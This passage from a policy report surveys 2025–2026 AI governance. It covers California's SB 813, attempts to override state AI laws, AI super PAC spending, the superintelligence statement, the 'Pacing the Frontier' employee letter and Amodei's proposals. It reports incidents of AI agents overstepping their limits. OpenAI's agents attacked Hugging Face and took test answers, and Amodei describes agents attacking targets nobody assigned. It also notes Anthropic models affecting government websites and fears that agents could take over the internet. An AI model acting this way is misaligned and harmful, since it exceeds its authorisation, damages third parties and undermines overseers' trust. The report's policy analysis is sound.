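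The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents trial lawyers, opposed the bill. It argued that a company could already tell a court that it had met a good certifier's standards, so the automatic defence would matter most when the standards were bad. Technology groups also opposed the bill, even though it offered their members near-immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce found terms such as "heightened care" too vague. The Chamber and the trade group TechNet also objected that the certifying bodies would exclude industry.

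| Version of SB 813 | Effect of certification or an audit on a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Court presumes that the developer took due care, but evidence can rebut this |
| January 2026 | No protection in the official summary |
| July 2026 | An audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |
| September 2026, as signed | Same as July |

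After legislators removed the legal protection, the trial lawyers were no longer listed as opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists several AI safety groups as supporters by July, while TechNet and the Chamber still objected. The July bill would have created a state commission to write safety standards at two levels. Legislators then also dropped the commission and gave a smaller role to the Government Operations Agency. The senate had passed an earlier version 31 to 7, and it approved the final text 37 to 0 on 30 August.

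Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the agency has another year to publish its criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations". Companies do not have to hire these organisations, which can take money from the companies they assess as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

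Under SB 813, an audit that follows the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The trial lawyers had said in 2025 that courts could already consider such evidence, so this clause gives developers very little in return for an audit. TechNet's complaint in January that the bill lacked clear incentives is more justified now. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that independent evaluation currently depends on the goodwill of a few frontier companies. SB 813 may make it easier to find a competent evaluator, but companies can still refuse to be evaluated.

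### Why legislators keep dropping liability

A liability rule needs few technical details, so it should be easier to write than a safety standard. The most obvious reason liability proposals have failed is cost, since damages after a disaster could reach billions of dollars, far more than the fines in SB 53. But cost does not explain why the EU adopted the Product Liability Directive, which can make companies pay without fault, and abandoned the AI Liability Directive, which would mostly have changed the rules of evidence. The product directive probably succeeded because the EU already had common rules on defective products and only had to update them. The AI directive would have affected national laws on fault and causation, on which member states have long struggled to agree.

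Insurers and trial lawyers explain even less. In California, trial lawyers helped to defeat a limit on liability, not an extension of it. Europe's directive failed even though Europe has no equally powerful trial bar. No insurer appears among the listed supporters or opponents of SB 813. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Gregory Allen, 2026) describes insurers withdrawing from AI risks, which could make companies more afraid of new liability, but withdrawing is different from lobbying against a bill.

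The third explanation, that existing law already applies, fits more of the cases. It gives legislators a reason to reject both new liability and new protection from it. Two lawsuits over chatbots, both brought under existing law, show that the claim is at least partly true. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the Character.AI app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design. That August the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California over his death, alleging negligence and defective design.

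But these cases leave the main questions open. The parties in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. The AI LEAD Act cites teenagers' deaths as a reason for a federal law, and Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* calls the future of such claims uncertain. Chatbot cases are simpler than lawsuits over many catastrophes would be, because the family knows which product the victim used and may have records of the conversations. Victims of a biological attack would have to show that a particular model had helped an attacker they might never identify.

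Existing law may be more flexible than this suggests. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), points out that a court doesn't need to examine a self-driving car's software to find fault when the car runs a red light. Porcaro argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) that American courts could apply existing strict liability for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, to advanced AI. After the Hugging Face attack, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents, which suggests they were considering existing law too.

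Even under a better liability statute, damages would depend on the harm done, so a developer would pay little for a dangerous failure that happened to do little harm. The attack by OpenAI's agents is an example. The company took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, according to reporting that Porcaro cites. But the agents are known to have taken little besides test answers, so even a successful lawsuit might produce only a small award.

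## The campaign to override state AI laws

In 2025, while state legislators were writing frontier-model laws, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years. They failed, but in December President Trump ordered his administration to challenge state laws in court, and technology investors put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 elections. These efforts went well beyond any single bill, so they are a good test of whether modest bills avoid backlash.

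### The ten-year ban

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the ban on 13 May 2025, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. The text barred states and cities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems (quoted in Hung 2026). States could still pass AI laws, but the summary predicted that few would pass laws they could not enforce.

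The ban covered far more than frontier models. Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* lists facial recognition and rules on hiring, housing and government benefits among the subjects the ban covered. The Markup (2025) reported that in California alone, the ban would have made more than 20 existing laws unenforceable and threatened another 30 bills. Congress would not have replaced them with federal rules.

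Republicans attached the ban to Trump's main tax and spending bill, which the House passed 215 to 214. A budget bill of this kind needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but everything in it must affect the federal budget. The Senate version therefore made the ban a condition of federal broadband grants.

Opponents on both the left and right wanted states to be able to pass AI laws, though they would have disagreed about what those laws should require. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned in *Stop AI Preemption* that the ban would end protections against discrimination, deepfakes and surveillance. Cochrane (2025), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, made a similar case in *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*. Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said "This is not innovation; it's abdication"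 in a statement published by the New York State Senate.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly agreed to a five-year version of the ban, then withdrew her support and proposed removing it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July. Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, also voted for removal, so the count overstates how many senators opposed the idea.

The ban's breadth helped to defeat it, because it threatened so many kinds of law that groups with little else in common united against it. Child-safety campaigners, for example, would have had much less reason to object to a ban on frontier-model laws alone.

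### The defence bill and the December order

In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried, with Trump's support, to add a new ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, but they gave up in early December. SB 53 was already law, so it has survived one attempt to override it, though this was a weak test because the proposal never reached a vote.

Trump then acted alone. His order of 11 December, Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave federal agencies several tasks:

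- The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose access to broadband money not used for building networks, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies had to consider giving grants only to states that had no conflicting AI law or that agreed not to enforce one while receiving the money.
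- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models change truthful answers.

This order could affect even state laws that required only disclosure, because it directed the Commerce Department to look for laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to publish or report information. A national disclosure standard could also replace much of SB 53.

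The order also directed two White House advisers to draft a federal law overriding conflicting state laws. The draft could not override state laws on child safety, computing and data-centre infrastructure, or the state's own use of AI. Laws on frontier-model safety were not exempt. The child-safety exemption may have been meant to divide the coalition that had defeated the ten-year ban. The exemptions applied only to the proposal for Congress, so the task force could still challenge a state child-safety law.

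In March 2026 the White House released a national AI policy framework, which focused on overriding state rules, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A bipartisan House draft in June was narrower, proposing a three-year bar on state laws aimed at AI model development. By early December Congress had not enacted the White House framework.

### The administration in court

On 24 April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. PPC Land (2026) describes this as the first time the federal government had directly joined a case against a state AI law. The department asked the court to declare the law invalid and block it. According to Fox News, the department and xAI argued that the law violated the First Amendment and the Fourteenth, which guarantees equal protection. Axios asked the department whether the lawsuit was part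 of the task force's work and got no answer (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

Colorado was an obvious first target because Trump's order had singled out only its law, but the state's legislators were already rewriting that law. Representative Brianna Titone told GovTech that work on a replacement had begun during the 2025 special session, and that the lawsuit therefore "doesn't have any relevance". Governor Polis signed the replacement less than three weeks after the department joined the case. Titone had an interest in denying that the state had given in to pressure, but the timing supports her claim that the rewrite had started earlier.

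No second case seems to have followed by early December, and the administration appears not to have sued over the frontier AI laws in California, New York or Illinois. A ruling that Colorado's law violated equal protection would have little bearing on those laws, since they do not concern discrimination. A broad free speech ruling could threaten them more, because they require companies to publish information.

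### Leading the Future and its rival

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate with them. It launched in August 2025 with $100 million. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) lists the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale among its backers. That November, during the attempt to amend the defence bill, its advocacy arm, Build American AI, began a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy. Build American AI's director said there was public demand for "a uniform national approach to AI", according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025).

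Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, founded the network Public First to counter Leading the Future. Both networks support candidates from both parties.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Notable donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million |
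| Spending by late June 2026, including allied groups | $22 million | Nearly $28 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million in support |

The spending totals come from Fortune (2026), and the figures for Bores's primary come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given millions to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that the money not go to elections.

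In November 2025, Leading the Future chose Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, as its first target. A month later Governor Hochul and legislators agreed to weaken the RAISE Act, but the attacks on Bores continued. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) reported that one $1 million advertisement criticised his past work at the software company Palantir. Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers, had co-founded Palantir.

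The group may also have worried about what Bores would do in Congress. In February he proposed independent safety testing of powerful models, mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents and a tax on large AI companies. These proposals went well beyond the final RAISE Act.

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in the Democratic primary on 23 June. The attacks' effect on the result is hard to judge. Public First and its allies spent more helping Bores than Leading the Future spent against him. Lasher had the support of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and a separate super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not replace Bores with an opponent of regulation.

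Newsday (2026) reported that Bores had warned the spending would deter other legislators. That would have helped the industry more than one seat in Congress. There is little sign of it so far, since Illinois's House approved mandatory audits with no votes against while the attacks were under way. Some legislators may have quietly dropped a bill, though, which the public record would not show.

### The November 2026 elections

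Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) counted 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. The law firm describes AI as a newly prominent issue that candidates from both parties campaigned on.

Leading the Future did poorly on election night. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, contrasts the group's results with big wins for pro-safety groups. Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, looks worse for both sides, because most Republicans backed by either network lost. But Democrats won in a landslide, so those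 defeats are weak evidence about the effect of AI money. Hashim also doubts that AI decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

By late October, the AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races, according to Sledge. That month Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, although OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors.

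Some candidates attacked their opponents for benefiting from that money. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found Democratic advertisements about AI or the power of technology companies in 136 federal and gubernatorial races, compared with two advertisements that mentioned "Big Tech" from 2020 to 2024. One in North Carolina attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout for having the support of an AI super PAC. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies, and many of the advertisements concerned data centres and the cost of living, so they are poor evidence that voters wanted frontier-model laws. They do suggest that the industry's campaign had provoked a backlash.

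Rijo (2026) says in *Democrats win Congress* that the result upended Republican plans to override state AI laws. Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger federal law that overrides fewer state rules. Trump would still have to sign it, and if Democrats hold 55 Senate seats, they would need five Republican votes to end a filibuster.

### What the campaign was reacting to

Supporters of overriding state laws most often complained that there were too many of them. The Washington Examiner cited about 1,000 AI bills that states and cities had passed or were considering, and said the ten-year ban was meant to prevent a patchwork of rules. Trump's order likewise objects to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". It also claims that some states regulate beyond their borders and that Colorado's law might make AI models produce false results.

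In a statement reproduced by Newsio (2025), the leaders of Leading the Future called the RAISE Act "a clear example of the patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the AI race. This is documented backlash against a particular bill. But they made the statement before Hochul weakened the act, so it does not show how they would have reacted to a bill that was modest from the start.

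Evidence about SB 1047 and SB 53 is less direct. Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* reports that many of Leading the Future's backers despised Scott Wiener for his work on both bills. If so, making SB 53 much weaker than SB 1047 did not win them over. Trump did not blame the open letters of 2023 in his order, nor did Leading the Future in its statement about Bores. The letters may have helped create the demand for state bills, but there is no documented link between them and this campaign.

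The evidence suggests that a modest bill is not safe from backlash. The ten-year ban would have blocked SB 53 as completely as Colorado's much broader law. Each narrow bill also adds to the number of state bills, so a hundred of them would strengthen the complaint about a patchwork of state laws more than one broad bill would.

A narrow scope may still help protect a law after it passes. The administration took Colorado to court but appears not to have challenged states with narrower frontier laws. xAI had already sued Colorado, and the administration particularly disliked rules on discrimination, which could also explain the difference.

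Leading the Future's stated complaint, the patchwork of state laws, may also not be its main one. The group wants regulation to be light as well as uniform, so it would probably oppose a strict national law even though that would end the patchwork.

### One national rule or many state rules

There is a good argument for a national rule. Developers offer the same model nationwide and cannot easily build a different one for each state. New York gives companies less time than California to report serious incidents, so a company with one reporting system will probably use the shorter deadline everywhere. If a state banned the release of certain models, developers might withhold them nationwide, even though people in other states had no vote on the ban. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that state officials lack. Fifty sets of rules would be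 especially difficult for small companies, which have fewer lawyers.

The last point is weak against the frontier laws, which impose their main duties only on large companies. It is stronger against laws like Colorado's, which cover ordinary businesses. States have also copied each other more than critics expected. Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote in *The State of State AI Law* (July 2025) that states might either create a patchwork or agree on principles that could become a wider standard. California, New York and Illinois have since largely agreed on such principles.

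The argument for a national rule supports having Congress write one, but the ten-year ban would have removed the state rules without replacing them. A federal law at least as strict as the state laws would give companies uniform rules without lowering safety requirements, though it could make mistakes harder to correct. For example, California's definition of a serious incident did not cover the Hugging Face attack. If Congress had copied that definition into a law that barred stricter state rules, no state could have closed the gap.

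## The statements of 2025 and 2026

On 22 October 2025, three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories asked for much more than the six-month pause of 2023. In the summer of 2026, employees of the AI companies published a far more cautious request. By the end of November 2026, one company's chief executive was asking Congress for a law that could stop a training run.

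### A prohibition with two conditions

The Statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public has given its "strong" consent. A short introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction. Like the Center for AI Safety in 2023, the Institute wanted to create common knowledge, this time of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

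The pause letter had a time limit, but this prohibition could last forever. The Statement names no one to judge whether its two conditions, scientific consensus and public consent, have been met. It doesn't say which scientists count towards a consensus, how many may dissent, or whether the public of one country can consent for the rest. It also names no government, although only governments could impose a prohibition. A ban on development would have to apply before anyone could test a finished system for superintelligence, so in practice the law would need a proxy such as training computation.

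The signatories were unusually varied. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, Hinton and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed, as did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Yoshua Bengio and five Nobel laureates.

The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the superintelligence statement on the first day, while the pause letter had about 20,000 after more than two weeks. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi soon reported 32,214 signatures on the statement, and the AI Safety Newsletter put the number above 50,000 by November.

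*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release for the Institute, announced the Statement together with a poll. According to Roussel and colleagues, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding. That is close to the first condition. But people can agree that companies should wait without supporting a legal ban, and the Statement does not specify whether 64% would count as strong buy-in.

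The American Enterprise Institute objected that a ban in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment, shortly after the Statement came out. Roussel and colleagues quote this objection and try to answer it with their model of two competing states, but the model partly supports the objection. In one of its four outcomes, the leading state fears a catastrophe enough to pause, while the trailing state sees a small chance of overtaking and keeps racing. A prohibition would then need the trailing state's agreement, and the Statement gives that state no reason to agree.

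### A bill that bans superintelligence

One member of Congress, the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer, signed the Statement. No bill, hearing or government decision that cites it seems to exist.

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill that came closest to what the October 2025 statement demanded. It would prohibit superintelligence permanently, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

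The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second criterion would cover an extremely dangerous system even if it were worse than people at many things. The bill is stricter than the Statement in one respect, because its ban is permanent, with no conditions for lifting it. It is both specific and very broad in reach. Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, which had struggled to agree on much smaller measures.

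### What the employees asked for

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The list later grew to 1,171. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, several founders of Anthropic, and senior safety staff at Google. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter.

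In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI systems could then improve faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development.

The employees ask the government to support an effort to build tools that would make it possible to slow down if somebody later decided to. They write that society "may need the option to buy time", but they don't ask anyone to use that option. Their concern is the use of AI to build better AI, rather than AI development in general. They set no deadline and do not list the tools, though a way to check what a rival's data centre is running would be an obvious candidate.

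Some news reports missed the distinction. A CNN story, published by ABC13 as *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), began by saying that staff had urged the government "to slow the pace" of AI development, although it quoted the actual request in the next sentence. Stan was more accurate in saying, "It is not a call to stop."

The mistake was understandable, because some of the signatories did want a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment beside the letter that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Dean Ball, another signatory, said that most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's" (quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before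 the government got involved. People with such different views could sign the same letter because it asked only for an option, but this also left officials with no particular measure to adopt or reject.

The employees' statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but the idea behind it was older. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing in June that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The employees' wording is similar enough to suggest that they were repeating a position Anthropic already held.

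The US government does not seem to have answered the letter, and no known bill or hearing cites it. The international part of the request has had a mixed reception at best. In early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Yet the White House had just taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

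### Amodei's September essay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the employees' letter. In June he had already written that the modest measures Anthropic used to ask for, such as transparency laws, had once seemed to be all that was possible but were no longer enough (Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*). On 12 September he dropped the conditional language and wrote, "We must slow the pace" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

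Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in the Hugging Face attack, a group of agents had fanatically pursued a goal by attacking targets nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

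His plan had three steps:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

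Amodei said that a pause had made "little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His point about technical research is fair, but the signatories of the pause letter also wanted to give regulators time to catch up, and regulators did need it. California's first frontier AI law took effect almost three years after the letter, and the European Commission could not punish a model developer until August 2026.

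The heads of rival companies agreed within hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman said he agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of the three committed his company to anything that day. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, though he had signed the pause letter in 2023.

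Amodei also conceded, as his critics stressed, that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China. Nobody outside China knows exactly how large that lead is.

### Washington's answer

Trump called the push for limits a "conspiracy" (Sloan and Jalonick, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026) and said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. House Democrats planned a private meeting on AI, and Sanders arranged a briefing with experts for fellow senators, but neither was a formal hearing on Amodei's plan.

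On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord was not legally binding, as the title of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) indicates. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

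The accord is the closest thing to an official response to any of these calls. Amodei later said it advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. A connection is plausible, because the accord came 17 days after his essay and some of its signatories were companies whose leaders had just supported him. But the accord leaves out his main request, a slower pace.

### The November proposals

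On 30 November Amodei turned his plan into what he called an early outline of legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". But he suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). That is more power than SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general before a model was built.

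The most specific proposal would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The faster AI research becomes, the more this wait would slow it. If a company takes four months to build each model and makes no progress during a 60-day wait, it finishes a new model every six months instead of every four. The real delay would probably be shorter, because staff could keep working with older models. If AI could build a successor in a day, a series of models that each helped build the next would be limited to about six a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait.

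Amodei was not the first to suggest such a limit. The recommendations that California published twelve days earlier would ban recursive self-improvement outright.

Other company leaders backed different ideas the same day. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control. The companies therefore agreed that governments should act, but did not agree on a text. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), an article in the conservative *National Review*, described a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

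| | Statement on Superintelligence | Pacing the Frontier | Amodei's November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | None named | US government | US Congress |
| Signatories | More than 50,000, mostly members of the public | 1,171 employees of AI companies | One chief executive |
| Main request | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met | Support work on tools for pacing | Pass a law with audits, a wait between models and a power to block training |
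| Reach | Very great | Very small, unless someone uses the tools | Great |
| Specificity | Little | Little | Moderate: a list of duties, but no bill text |
| Bill or hearing known to cite it | None | None | None |

Amodei's November proposals are the only ones of the three that a congressional drafter could start from, though an essay by one person is not a broad statement in the usual sense. They are also unusual in being both far-reaching and supported by a company that the law would bind. In 2024, by contrast, Anthropic had asked California to act mainly after harm occurred, and OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 altogether.

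### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators but small ones can't, and that the plan would not work for the many small models that businesses build for themselves.

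The strength of the charge depends on which companies would be covered. If Congress used SB 53's thresholds, a business that adapts a small model would have no new duties. The charge is harder to dismiss for a company just above the threshold, with revenue of perhaps $600 million, which would need the same kind of evaluators as a rival many times its size. VandeHei and Allen point out that exempting small developers also has a drawback, because safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

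Sacks had argued differently in September. He said that if the companies believed they should slow down, they could do so without the government, and if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", as quoted by Berkowitz. The employees had anticipated this argument in July, when they wrote that competition keeps any one company from slowing alone. Still, a company can show that it means what it says by making some sacrifice. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. These are real sacrifices, though small compared with the slowdown the two men recommend, and either company may have had other reasons for them.

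### Are insiders more credible?

Insiders know things about the danger that nobody else does. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting from late November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Outside academics and legislators have no way to form that opinion.

AI companies have mixed interests in a slowdown. It would delay their new products, but a shared one would also protect whichever company is ahead. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* says it would be "pretty convenient" for a company with billions of dollars coming in if its competitors stopped. In Scientific American, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big companies of jumping on a "hype train" about self-improving AI. Brockman's position is especially hard to interpret, because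 he asked for shared limits in November after helping to fund Leading the Future, which campaigns for light regulation.

The employees who endorsed the Sanders bill are harder to accuse of serving their companies, since the bill would ban what several of those companies are trying to build. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". However, only a few employees endorsed the bill, and they could be sincere and still be wrong.

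The executives' warnings have also irritated people in Washington. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, wrote to Amodei to complain about "panic-inducing commentary". Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, said that people cannot trust billionaires to keep them safe. Officials were angry that Amodei had attended the September gathering with Trump without disclosing incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials about the incidents on 8 October, and says it did so once its reviews were complete. Its draft bill for Congress, parts of which it soon disowned, caused further distrust.

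That episode damages Amodei's standing as a lobbyist more than it weakens his evidence about the technology. If anything, an undisclosed incident strengthens the case for the embedded evaluators he proposes, who could have reported it without waiting for the company. People with less at stake are better placed to judge his other proposals, and some have begun to do so. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* introduces an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how seriously to take self-improving AI and whether it justifies slowing down.

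## Frontier-model bills in Congress

Advocates had been lobbying Congress for a frontier-model law for more than three years when Amodei asked for one in November 2026. The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group that opened in June 2023 and closed in 2025, promoted an ambitious bill and several modest ones, but Congress passed none of them. In 2026 members of Congress began drafting their own frontier-model bills, none of which had become law by early December. Much of the debate was about how many state laws Congress should override in exchange for a national standard.

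### The Center for AI Policy

The Center published the Responsible AI Act, a model bill proposing a form of licensing, in April 2024 and revised it a year later to appeal more to Republicans. In the revised version, private auditors would examine the most advanced general-purpose systems, and a small new government office could block a release if it found the audit unsatisfactory. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, argued that evaluators had little bargaining power as long as no law required companies to hire them, so companies could rush the tests or hand over an unfinished version of the model.

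Under the bill, the largest data centres would also have to meet security standards and identify their customers, and wholesalers would have to report when they sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter. If several companies contributed to a catastrophe, victims could recover the full damages from any of them, so a developer could owe the full amount if its business partner had no money. The Center wanted the government to be able to impose a pause but did not call for one. Employees of the AI companies took much the same position in their 2026 letter.

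In 2025 the Center added three smaller requests: whistleblower protection, better cybersecurity and planning for frontier models. It drafted a separate model bill for each.

Green-Lowe counted 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years, when the Center's staff averaged about six. Three offices accepted the Center's edits to their bills, such as wider powers for a safety office, but those bills did not pass. He declined to name the offices because that would have breached Washington etiquette, so outsiders cannot check how much the edits mattered. He was also appealing for donations at the time, which gave him a reason to present the record favourably.

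The Center closed because it ran out of money. A former employee blamed this partly on the Center, which had hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and lost two founding members after disagreements about direction. The employee also blamed donors, who preferred to fund research and worried that lobbying could make AI safety a partisan issue or lock in bad rules. The employee, who was encouraging people to fund more advocacy, conceded that nobody really knew how much the Center had achieved.

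Both ambitious and modest requests failed, so this history offers little evidence about which work better. Green-Lowe blamed the 118th Congress, which sat until January 2025 and passed very little. Even the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a $5 million measure to help sellers of synthetic DNA check their customers, made no progress, and the Center was the only group listed as endorsing it. Even modest bills need advocates, and the Center had few allies pushing for them in Congress.

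### The Great American AI Act

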